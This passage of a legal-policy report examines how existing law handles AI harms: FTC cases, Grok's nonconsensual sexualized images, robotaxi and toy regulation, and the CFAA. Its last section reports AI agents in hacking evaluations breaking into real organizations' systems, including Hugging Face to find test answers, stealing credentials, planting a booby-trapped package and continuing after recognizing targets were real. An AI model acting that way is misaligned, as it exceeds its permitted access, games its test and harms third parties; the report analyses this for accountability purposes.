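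The statute and the alleged facts stayed the same over those fifteen months, but the commissioners disagreed about when a company is responsible for what customers do with a tool it sells, and about how much harm the FTC must show first. In *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, Hogan Lovells interprets the reversal as a sign that the agency will require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. Requiring evidence that harm has already happened would be stricter than the statute, which also covers practices "likely to cause" injury.

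The dissenters had a point, because the complaint didn't identify a single shopper whom a Rytr review had misled. But nobody has honest opinions about tens of thousands of purchases, so it was reasonable to infer that some subscribers were faking reviews. The order was harder to defend. It took the feature away from people who only wanted help wording an honest review, when the FTC could have asked for a limit on the number of reviews or told Rytr to stop inventing details.

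People who post fake reviews are breaking the law either way, and a 2024 FTC rule covers reviews written by AI. The legal uncertainty is about the toolmaker. The Rytr case illustrates a drawback of relying on broad statutory language, which lets an agency act without new legislation but also lets the agency's next majority reverse that action. A company that wants to build a similar product can't safely rely on either reading.

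### Companion chatbots and the FTC's work in 2026

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement, and what they do with the conversations. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand answers without accusing a company of wrongdoing.

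An FTC inquiry is a sensible way to prepare an unfairness case, since the companies hold most of the evidence about injuries and possible safeguards. But it doesn't change what any chatbot does, and a company that gives the FTC alarming answers faces no penalty unless the agency then brings a case.

A presidential order of December 2025 helped set the terms for enforcement in 2026. It told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output. The theory is that a state which makes a company change an accurate answer is making it deceive its customers. This would stretch the FTC Act at least as far as the Rytr case did, but to reduce regulation, so the administration does not seem to consistently prefer a narrow reading of the statute.

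In May 2026 the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal duty took effect, and the FTC enforces it. The new statute treats a breach of that duty like a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek a fine for a first breach, which is a better remedy than it had against DoNotPay.

### State attorneys general

States have their own consumer-protection laws, many of which allow fines for a first offence. Attorneys general began by announcing that these laws covered AI. Massachusetts published an advisory in April 2024, and California published two in January 2025. The advisories explained how uses of AI could violate the rules on deception, discrimination and privacy. Such documents reduce legal uncertainty and take few resources to produce, but a court doesn't have to agree with them.

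In September 2024, Texas reached a settlement under its consumer-protection law with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool that summarized patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged was probably inaccurate and misleading. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid nothing, but agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would explain what they meant and how it calculated them. It also agreed to tell customers about harmful uses of the product that it knew of or should have known of.

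The settlement with Pieces was useful even though it included no payment, because hospitals can't easily test a hallucination rate themselves and need an honest explanation of the number. But it set no minimum for accuracy, so Pieces could have complied by advertising less.

Massachusetts went beyond advertising in July 2025, when it reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI lending models for discrimination, and that using the default rate at an applicant's college as a factor disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Lending law already prohibited discrimination and applied to formulas, so the state did not need an AI statute to bring the case.

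States have also brought harder cases over chatbots. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. The state said My AI had advised accounts posing as minors on how to hide alcohol and drugs from their parents. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under the state's consumer-protection and privacy laws, alleging that the company had marketed its chatbots as harmless entertainment while exposing children to sexual content and encouragement to hurt themselves. Both states combined claims about what the companies told parents, which resemble the claims in Pieces, with claims about what the chatbots did to children. The claims about the chatbots' conduct raise most of the same disputes over design, speech and causation as private suits, although a state doesn't always have to prove that a particular child was harmed.

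### The Grok images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users found that they could reply to a photograph of a woman they didn't know, ask Grok to undress her, and have it post the result publicly. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week ending January 1. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people presented as women.

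Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample. It counted sexualized images that appeared to show children, some of which may not meet the legal definition. Likewise, a humiliating picture of an adult in a bikini can fall outside a law about nudity.

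An audit has to separate the user who typed the request, X, which displayed the result, and xAI, which supplied the tool.

#### United Kingdom

Existing law reached users most easily. Britain had already made it a crime to share an intimate image of someone without consent, including an AI-generated one, or to possess a sexual image of a child, but merely making an intimate image of an adult without consent was not yet a crime. A new law was the right way to close this gap, and Parliament had passed one in 2025 that made it an offence to create or request such an image. Ministers left it unused for months and brought it into force on February 6, 2026, after the Grok scandal.

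The Online Safety Act requires platforms such as X to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep it from users and remove it quickly. The regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into X on January 12, and by January 15 X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Public anger and pressure from other governments must also have contributed to the change. The fix was incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

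The formal case has moved more slowly, and eleven months after the images appeared, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography, but X had corrected this, and Ofcom made no finding on whether X had broken its duties to children. If Ofcom decides that X failed on illegal content, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

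The act did not reach all of xAI's business. Grok is also available outside X, as a separate chatbot. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot escapes the act altogether if:

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
- it does not search several websites or databases to produce its answers;
- it cannot generate pornography.

Much of a chatbot's output is not covered even when the chatbot is. For example, a man might use standalone Grok to digitally undress a colleague in a photo and keep the picture on his phone. If the picture is pornographic, the provider must check his age, which protects children from seeing it but does not help the colleague. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate standalone Grok's creation of illegal images.

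This is a gap in the coverage of online-safety law, identified by a regulator that had every reason to interpret its powers broadly. Other British laws cover part of the case. The man himself can now be prosecuted, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, is investigating both X and xAI over the use of people's personal data. But no one could use the safety law written for this kind of harm to make xAI assess the risk before releasing the feature. Early in 2026, the government promised to bring all chatbots under the act's duties on illegal content and to make it a crime to supply tools designed for undressing people.

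Ofcom has also used its existing powers to raise what it expects of platforms. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

#### European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. A platform must also assess a new feature before releasing it if the feature could critically change those risks. On January 26, the European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had done this for Grok. In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry into X's handling of personal data.

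In the case of Grok on X, the EU already had a law meant to prevent harm before it happened. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it, and she doubts that Europe needs new provisions when it hasn't vigorously enforced the existing ones. She is probably right about Grok. The Commission appears to have published no preliminary findings by early December, so for now this is an enforcement gap, with some legal uncertainty about which connected services a platform must assess.

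Her argument is weaker for websites dedicated to undressing people in images. The heaviest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that the ten most popular undressing sites together had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Even if every visit came from a different person, no site would be close to the threshold.

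The EU filled this gap by amending the AI Act. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. Governments and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, and it took effect on December 2. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) sets out its terms. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic media of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

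- producing such material is what the system is for;
- the system's design makes such results foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider has not taken reasonable technical measures to prevent them.

In the European Parliament press release *AI Act*, the legislator Michael McNamara called this "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". That is accurate for an app built to undress people, but for a general image generator like Grok, the ban works more like a duty to install adequate safeguards. It also makes a toolmaker responsible for misuse it could foresee and reasonably prevent, which is a fairly clear answer to the question that divided the FTC over Rytr.

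According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and people can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. On the same day, the Commission used the older Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps away from users.

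On the morning the ban began, Mantzarlis found nine of the ten most popular sites still available in Germany and Italy. He and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman, to avoid undressing a real person. None refused the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The test can't prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and this woman didn't exist. The results suggest that the sites' main safeguard is a box where users confirm they have consent. One day is too short to judge the ban, but operators willing to run such sites may be hard to trace or fine.

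#### United States

In the United States, the Take It Down Act had made it a federal crime in May 2025 to publish nude or sexually explicit fakes, so the law reached users who published them. The Act doesn't make it a crime to create such an image of an adult and keep it private, and its definition of an intimate image leaves out most bikini pictures. X's duty to remove images didn't begin until May 2026, four months after the first victims needed it.

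State authorities used general law against xAI itself. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on January 14 and two days later sent a letter demanding that xAI stop creating and distributing the images, citing the state's laws on deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and unfair competition. Such a letter is not binding without a court order.

The FTC also had a credible unfairness case. The injury was serious, women who had posted a photograph could hardly avoid it, and digitally undressing them had no obvious benefit. The agency had used the same law in 2015 against Craig Brittain, who ran a website of intimate pictures posted without consent. The harm from Grok was also real rather than hypothetical, which matters under the narrow reading of the law that ended the Rytr order.

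In January 2026 the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. The EU's amendment instead targets the tools used to make the deepfakes. General law can sometimes be used against these tools too. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in 2024 under California's unfair-competition law, and by June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or were no longer available in California.

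### Where the old powers ran out

| Conduct | What authorities managed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising abilities that nobody had tested | Settlements with DoNotPay and Pieces | Covered, with weak remedies |
| Selling a tool that customers use for fake reviews | An order, later withdrawn | Legal uncertainty |
| Letting Grok post sexualized images on X | Open investigations in the UK and EU | Enforcement gap so far |
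| Making illegal images in standalone Grok, in the UK | Nothing under the Online Safety Act | Coverage gap |
| Running a small undressing site in the EU | A new ban from December 2026 | Coverage gap, closed on paper |

Existing powers worked best when a company had said something false or made a decision the law already regulated, such as refusing a loan. They worked less well when the company had supplied a tool and someone else had chosen whom to harm with it. General law can cover toolmakers, but an official or judge must decide how much misuse the company should have expected, and that decision can easily change, as it did in the Rytr case.

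The British and European investigations are also weak evidence that general law is enough, because they rely on recent statutes written for online platforms, the Online Safety Act of 2023 and the Digital Services Act of 2022. Ofcom could send X binding demands for information within a week of opening its case because Parliament had recently given it that power.

Authorities have asked for faster powers as well as broader ones. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's payments, advertising or internet access. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online-safety work, explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom can start this process only while a breach is continuing, and that it needs nearly as much evidence for an interim order as for a full one. He suggests lowering the evidence threshold for interim orders and giving Ofcom a new power, with safeguards,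 to require urgent action itself while it investigates. With that power, Ofcom might have made X switch off Grok's image editing in January until someone had checked that the fix worked.

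## How does product-safety law deal with AI in cars, toys and medical devices?

Some safety regulators already have the kind of urgent power that Ofcom is asking for. In November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways within days of two incidents in which nobody was hurt. The DMV didn't need a victim to sue or a court to decide whether Waymo had been careless.

Conditions for applying existing law first are best in fields like this one, which had a safety regulator before AI arrived. The regulator can act on a risk before anyone is injured and can make companies hand over information. The record is fullest for cars. The regulator for medical software has stronger powers but is an awkward fit, and the toy regulator's rules mostly cover a toy's physical parts.

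### The regulators' tools

Safety regulators mainly use four powers:

- Approval before sale: the maker must show that a product is safe enough before anyone can buy it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires this for the riskiest medical devices.
- Permits: a company needs permission to operate, and can lose it. The California DMV (2025) bars any autonomous vehicle from public service until it has approved the maker's application. For cars, the maker must first complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.
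- Mandatory reports: companies must tell the regulator about accidents. A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets deadlines that depend on the type of crash, as ArentFox Schiff's *Cruise Agrees to Consent Order with NHTSA for Failure to Comply* explains.
- Recalls: the maker must fix or withdraw a product with a safety defect, at its own expense.

NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and seat belts. NHTSA's recall power is broader. Under a 1966 law, it applies to any defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, so NHTSA can pursue a recall over software that misjudges a school bus even if no standard covers the problem.

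### Cruise: the penalty for leaving something out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Then it started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

According to NHTSA's consent order with Cruise, the company sent the agency a video of the whole incident the next day. Cruise left the dragging out of the written report it filed later that day, which the standing order required, and out of a second report due within ten days. It described the dragging in an updated report the following month. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise maintained that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith.

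The DMV used the strongest power first, suspending Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash. It said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and, about a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as ABC7 News' *NHTSA* (2024) reported.

The fines took longer, and Cruise did not agree to pay NHTSA $1.5 million until September 2024. It also agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving the agency a false record to influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. California's utilities commission had already fined it $112,500, according to EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors’ Cruise $1.5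 Million for Crash Reporting Violations*. The three payments total about $2.1 million, which is very little for General Motors. Losing the permit mattered far more, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

NHTSA had the video from the start, so Cruise hadn't completely hidden the dragging. But an agency that receives large numbers of crash reports can't check each one against the footage, so it has to be able to punish misleading accounts. The reporting duty also narrows an enforcement gap common with other AI products, such as Character.AI, which had no such deadline when Sewell Setzer died. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed its required report five days later (NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* (2026)).

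### Benavides v. Tesla: six years to a verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. McGee bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

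In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a crash involving its Autopilot system. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of covering a loss. The jury applied existing product-liability law, without a new legal category for Autopilot, and divided the blame between a careless driver and the company whose system he was relying on.

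Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese technology report. That cut would reduce the punitive damages to about $130 million. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court failed to apply Florida's cap.

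A Florida state senator also proposed limiting the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. His bill died in committee in March 2026, but he could reintroduce it. Existing law covered the harm here, and some officials responded by trying to narrow the law. People usually expect an audit of existing law to find either that it covers a harm or that a new rule is needed.

The recall power was faster than the lawsuit, but still slow. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on inattentive drivers, after a two-year NHTSA investigation that began with crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The recall came more than four and a half years after Benavides Leon's death. Her case is also of limited use for driverless cars, because the jury put two-thirds of the blame on an inattentive driver, and a driverless car has none. Other Autopilot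 cases may add little precedent because Tesla has been settling some of them, including one in September 2026 (Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026)).

### Waymo's recalls: quick fixes that didn't always hold

Waymo's recall reports give unusually exact dates, so it's possible to see how fast the system works.

| Fault | First known event | What happened to the cars | Recall |
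|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | By February 2024 | Updated by December 26, 2024 | Decided May 1, 2025 |
| Passing stopped school buses | September 22, 2025 | Updated by November 17, 2025 | Decided December 2, 2025 |
| Driving into flooded roads | April 20, 2026 | Restricted the same day | Filed May 6, 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | April 11, 2026 | Restricted in April and May, updated by June 29 | Decided June 8, 2026 |
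| Driving in closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | Kept off freeways from November, no software fix yet | Filed November 19, 2026 |

In the first two cases, Waymo had updated the whole fleet before it decided on a recall. For the gates and chains, the decision came four months after the update, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records long discussions about how the cars' risk compared with that of human drivers. After the flood, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA (2026).

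A recall of this kind makes little immediate difference to the cars. Waymo owns them all and can update them remotely, so nobody has to bring a vehicle to a garage. The recall still matters because the company must explain the fault publicly and commit to a remedy, which NHTSA can check later.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school-bus fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software sometimes treated a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, so the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this, so police elsewhere had ticketed driverless cars, which the officers in San Bruno thought they couldn't do.

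NHTSA's own investigation, *Investigation PE25013* (2025), began on October 17 because of media reports. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off. NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked the company whether it would comply (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo agreed to a recall but not to the pause. Austin could do little about that because a 2017 Texas law barred cities from regulating driverless cars, and Texas did not yet have a state permit like California's that an official could restrict.

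In November 2026, eleven months after the recall, NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In January, a car passed a bus after a remote human assistant gave it a wrong answer, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, so not every incident was a software fault. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, although police don't see every violation.

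### The freeway bar

Waymo's trouble with construction zones followed a similar course until California intervened. On May 18, 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company restricted freeway driving, improved how its software recognizes construction zones, and began to resume service on June 25, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The problem returned in the fall, when Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

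On November 11, the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar it from freeways, citing three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 and another that had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic. (Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the first incident to November 5, but the recall papers and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* fit November 9 better, which would mean the DMV acted two days later.) The bar applies until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority, to "evaluate our performance", according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

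Waymo filed its federal recall eight days after the California order and was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The state's power over the permit was the fastest of the powers in these cases. It was also well targeted, since the cars could keep driving on city streets.

The DMV's decision to keep Waymo's cars off freeways looks reasonable. Waymo says its cars have 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, but an average over all its miles doesn't reveal much about the danger to a road crew standing behind a row of cones. The company had also already had one chance to fix the problem. Still, if the 82 percent figure holds on freeways, some people who now travel with a human driver are less safe than before. Nobody will blame the DMV for their crashes, which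 is Dickinson's complaint about cautious regulators.

It is less clear whose argument the decision supports. California's permit system, like the CFAA, began as a law for a new technology, in this case a 2012 statute on autonomous vehicles. Britain has since passed its own Automated Vehicles Act. But the recall power is general and sixty years old. The reporting order falls in between, since NHTSA used its general authority to create a duty only for automated driving. The recalls and reports fairly support applying existing law first, while the freeway bar is better evidence for writing some rules early.

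### Toys: small parts and large conversations

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of toys with AI chatbots inside. The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear sold by FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches in a home, and explained how to light a match. In longer conversations it discussed sexual fetishes in some detail. The testers were adults who brought up sex themselves, so the tests show that the bear could say these things to a child, but not how often it would.

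American toy law is strict about physical hazards, but its mandatory safety standard has no test for what a toy says. The standard covers small parts, sharp edges, toxic materials, flammability, batteries and noise levels, and an independent laboratory must test a toy before sale.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission also has a more general power to order a recall of a consumer product if a defect creates a substantial risk of injury, and the law doesn't require the injury to come from a physical part. The commission could therefore argue that a toy bear that teaches a four-year-old to light matches is defective. FoloToy would presumably answer that a lot more has to happen before a fire starts, including a parent leaving matches within reach. In an audit, this would count as legal uncertainty, which a test case could resolve.

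Product-safety law is harder to apply when an AI toy talks to a child about sex. The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, and a disturbing conversation with a teddy bear usually causes none of these. This looks like a gap in product-safety law. Other laws cover part of it, such as the ban on deceptive advertising and the federal privacy law that protects recordings of young children's voices.

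Companies acted before regulators did. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models because FoloToy had broken OpenAI's usage policies, and FoloToy withdrew its AI toys for a safety review. This was quicker than almost any recall. But one of the toys, Kumma, was back on sale within weeks, and parents had only the company's assurance that it was now safe.

In December 2025 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to toymakers to ask about their safeguards. The next month Steve Padilla, a California state senator, proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with companion chatbots for children, to give regulators time to write rules. The EU had already agreed on a new general toy law that requires makers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health when they assess safety. Most of the law's duties don't apply until August 2030.

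The EU's change fits the existing-law-first approach better because it broadens the meaning of toy safety for all digital toys, with or without AI. However, it lets today's toys stay on sale for years. Padilla's ban would work sooner but would also keep out well-designed toys. A quicker version of the EU's change would be better than either. For example, an amendment could let the American commission treat psychological harm to children as an injury.

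### Medical software that changes after approval

Suppose a hospital buys FDA-reviewed software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Six months later, the maker retrains it on images from a new type of scanner, and it now gives different answers for some patients. Under the traditional approach, a significant change like this needs a new submission to the FDA. Patients get an outdated version while the maker waits, but if the maker releases the update without waiting, the FDA's approval covers only a version no longer in use.

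*Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes Sharkey's argument that approval before sale suits products that stay the same, whereas an adaptive AI system may change after it is sold. She describes the FDA as moving towards monitoring devices after sale, and thinks product liability should support that monitoring. She says lawsuits have an "information-forcing" function because they bring out risks that neither the company nor the agency knew about at the start.

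In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most product-liability claims against the maker of a medical device that has passed the FDA's full review. Makers of devices that took the lighter route, by showing that they were "substantially equivalent" to something already on sale, don't get this protection. Sharkey proposes that courts should let a claim proceed if it reveals a risk the FDA didn't consider when it approved the device. This seems sensible, since the agency can't have weighed a risk it didn't know about, but judges would have the difficult task of establishing what the FDA knew.

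The FDA also has a way to approve changes in advance. Congress authorized it in December 2022, and the agency calls it a predetermined change control plan. For AI software, the maker submits three things with the device:

- a description of the changes it expects to make;
- the method it will use to develop and test each change, with the results a new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

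If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The stroke company might promise to test each retrained version on a fixed set of scans labeled by radiologists, and to release it only if it misses no more strokes than the old one. Any change outside the plan goes through the ordinary process.

This largely solves the problem of algorithms that keep learning, which is on Gutierrez's list, and Congress did it by amending general device law. However, the plan covers only changes that the maker could foresee, and the FDA relies on the company to run its own tests honestly. The Cruise case shows why the agency would need to check those tests.

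### Which gaps come from AI?

The gap in toy law comes from the safety commission's remit, which covers bodily injury and illness. If a toymaker in 1995 had sold a doll with a tape that told children where their parents kept the matches, the commission would have faced the same question that AI toys raise, which is whether speech can make a toy defective. AI makes the gap more urgent because a toymaker can listen to a whole tape before selling the doll but can't check everything a chatbot will say.

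The FDA's authority over software has a similar limit, because it depends largely on what the maker intends the software to do. A program sold to diagnose strokes is a medical device, but a general chatbot usually isn't, even if many people describe their symptoms to it. Austin's trouble with the school buses was also a matter of authority, because no local official had the power to keep the cars off the road at certain hours.

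The technology does create two difficulties. Software can become dangerous after a regulator or company has checked it, as happened when an update changed how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. Fixes are also hard to verify. An inspector can examine a new brake hose, but Waymo's June remedy for construction zones seemed adequate until the cars encountered different cones in October. Regulators can deal with much of this under existing law if they get the data and keep testing after the recall, which requires engineers and money more than a new statute.

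The car cases are good evidence that an agency can handle new technology with its existing powers when it already has staff, reports and a permit it can restrict. No American agency has all of these for general-purpose chatbots.

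## What did the 2026 break-ins by AI agents show about hacking and liability law?

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. (An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.) No American regulator has to approve such tests, so lawyers turned to hacking statutes and ordinary liability law. The hacking statutes fit badly because they punish intentional break-ins, and nobody at these companies appears to have intended one. Negligence law fits much better, though no court seems to have applied it yet to a break-in by an AI agent.

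### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. No human told them to do this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They ran code on dozens of servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and copied some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

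Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations, and published the details in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false. The models behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real:

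- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognized that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. It considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it wasn't.
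- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the company was real, and stopped.

The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Meta and Google have made similar disclosures, according to the Associated Press's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). OpenAI later told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made only 27 of those incidents public. The agents' other targets included the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites.

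### The CFAA: access without authorization

The CFAA, the main US hacking law, contains several offenses. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, discuss four that could matter here:

- intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information;
- accessing a computer without authorization in order to defraud someone;
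- knowingly transmitting code that intentionally causes damage;
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causing damage.

Unauthorized access is easy to show, because Hugging Face never agreed to let anyone in to look for test answers, and the agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. The *Van Buren* decision doesn't help OpenAI, because it protects people who misuse information they were entitled to see, and OpenAI wasn't entitled to see this information. The agents also obtained information, so their acts match the first offense on the list.

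Intent is much harder to prove. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites a Justice Department policy that requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that the agents were inside Hugging Face while it was happening.

Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the current statute. Ryan Calo, the law professor who doubts that judges will hold AI makers strictly liable, also thinks a criminal case would probably fail, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026).

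### Does recklessness solve the problem?

Cohen and colleagues think a company might be guilty of the fourth offense, which requires only recklessness about the damage. On their theory, a company disregards a known risk if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software flaws, and leaves it some connection to the outside world.

But the fourth offense also requires someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Recklessness matters only for the damage that follows. Congress wrote the offense for someone like a burglar who breaks into a shop and knocks over a candle, burning the place down. OpenAI looks more like a man whose badly trained dog gets into the shop and knocks over the same candle.

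The damage requirement could also be hard to meet. The CFAA defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Copying a dataset may not count as damage, though running unwanted code on someone's servers might.

The law firm's two precedents have the same weakness. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. The program ran without further instructions from him and caused damage he hadn't intended. But Morris wrote it to get into other people's computers, and the court held that the government had to prove only that he intended the access. *Morris* is therefore useful against a company that admits it intended the access but denies intending the harm. It is less useful against OpenAI, which can say that it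 intended neither.

In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a car owner complained that a remote software update had damaged his car's system. A federal court in Georgia found that he had adequately alleged intent. Porsche had chosen to send the update, but nobody at OpenAI chose to send agents to Hugging Face.

A court could still stretch the word "intentionally". OpenAI did want its agents to break into the practice targets in the test, and a judge might decide that this was enough. But courts usually resolve serious doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, so Bailey's view seems the safer prediction.

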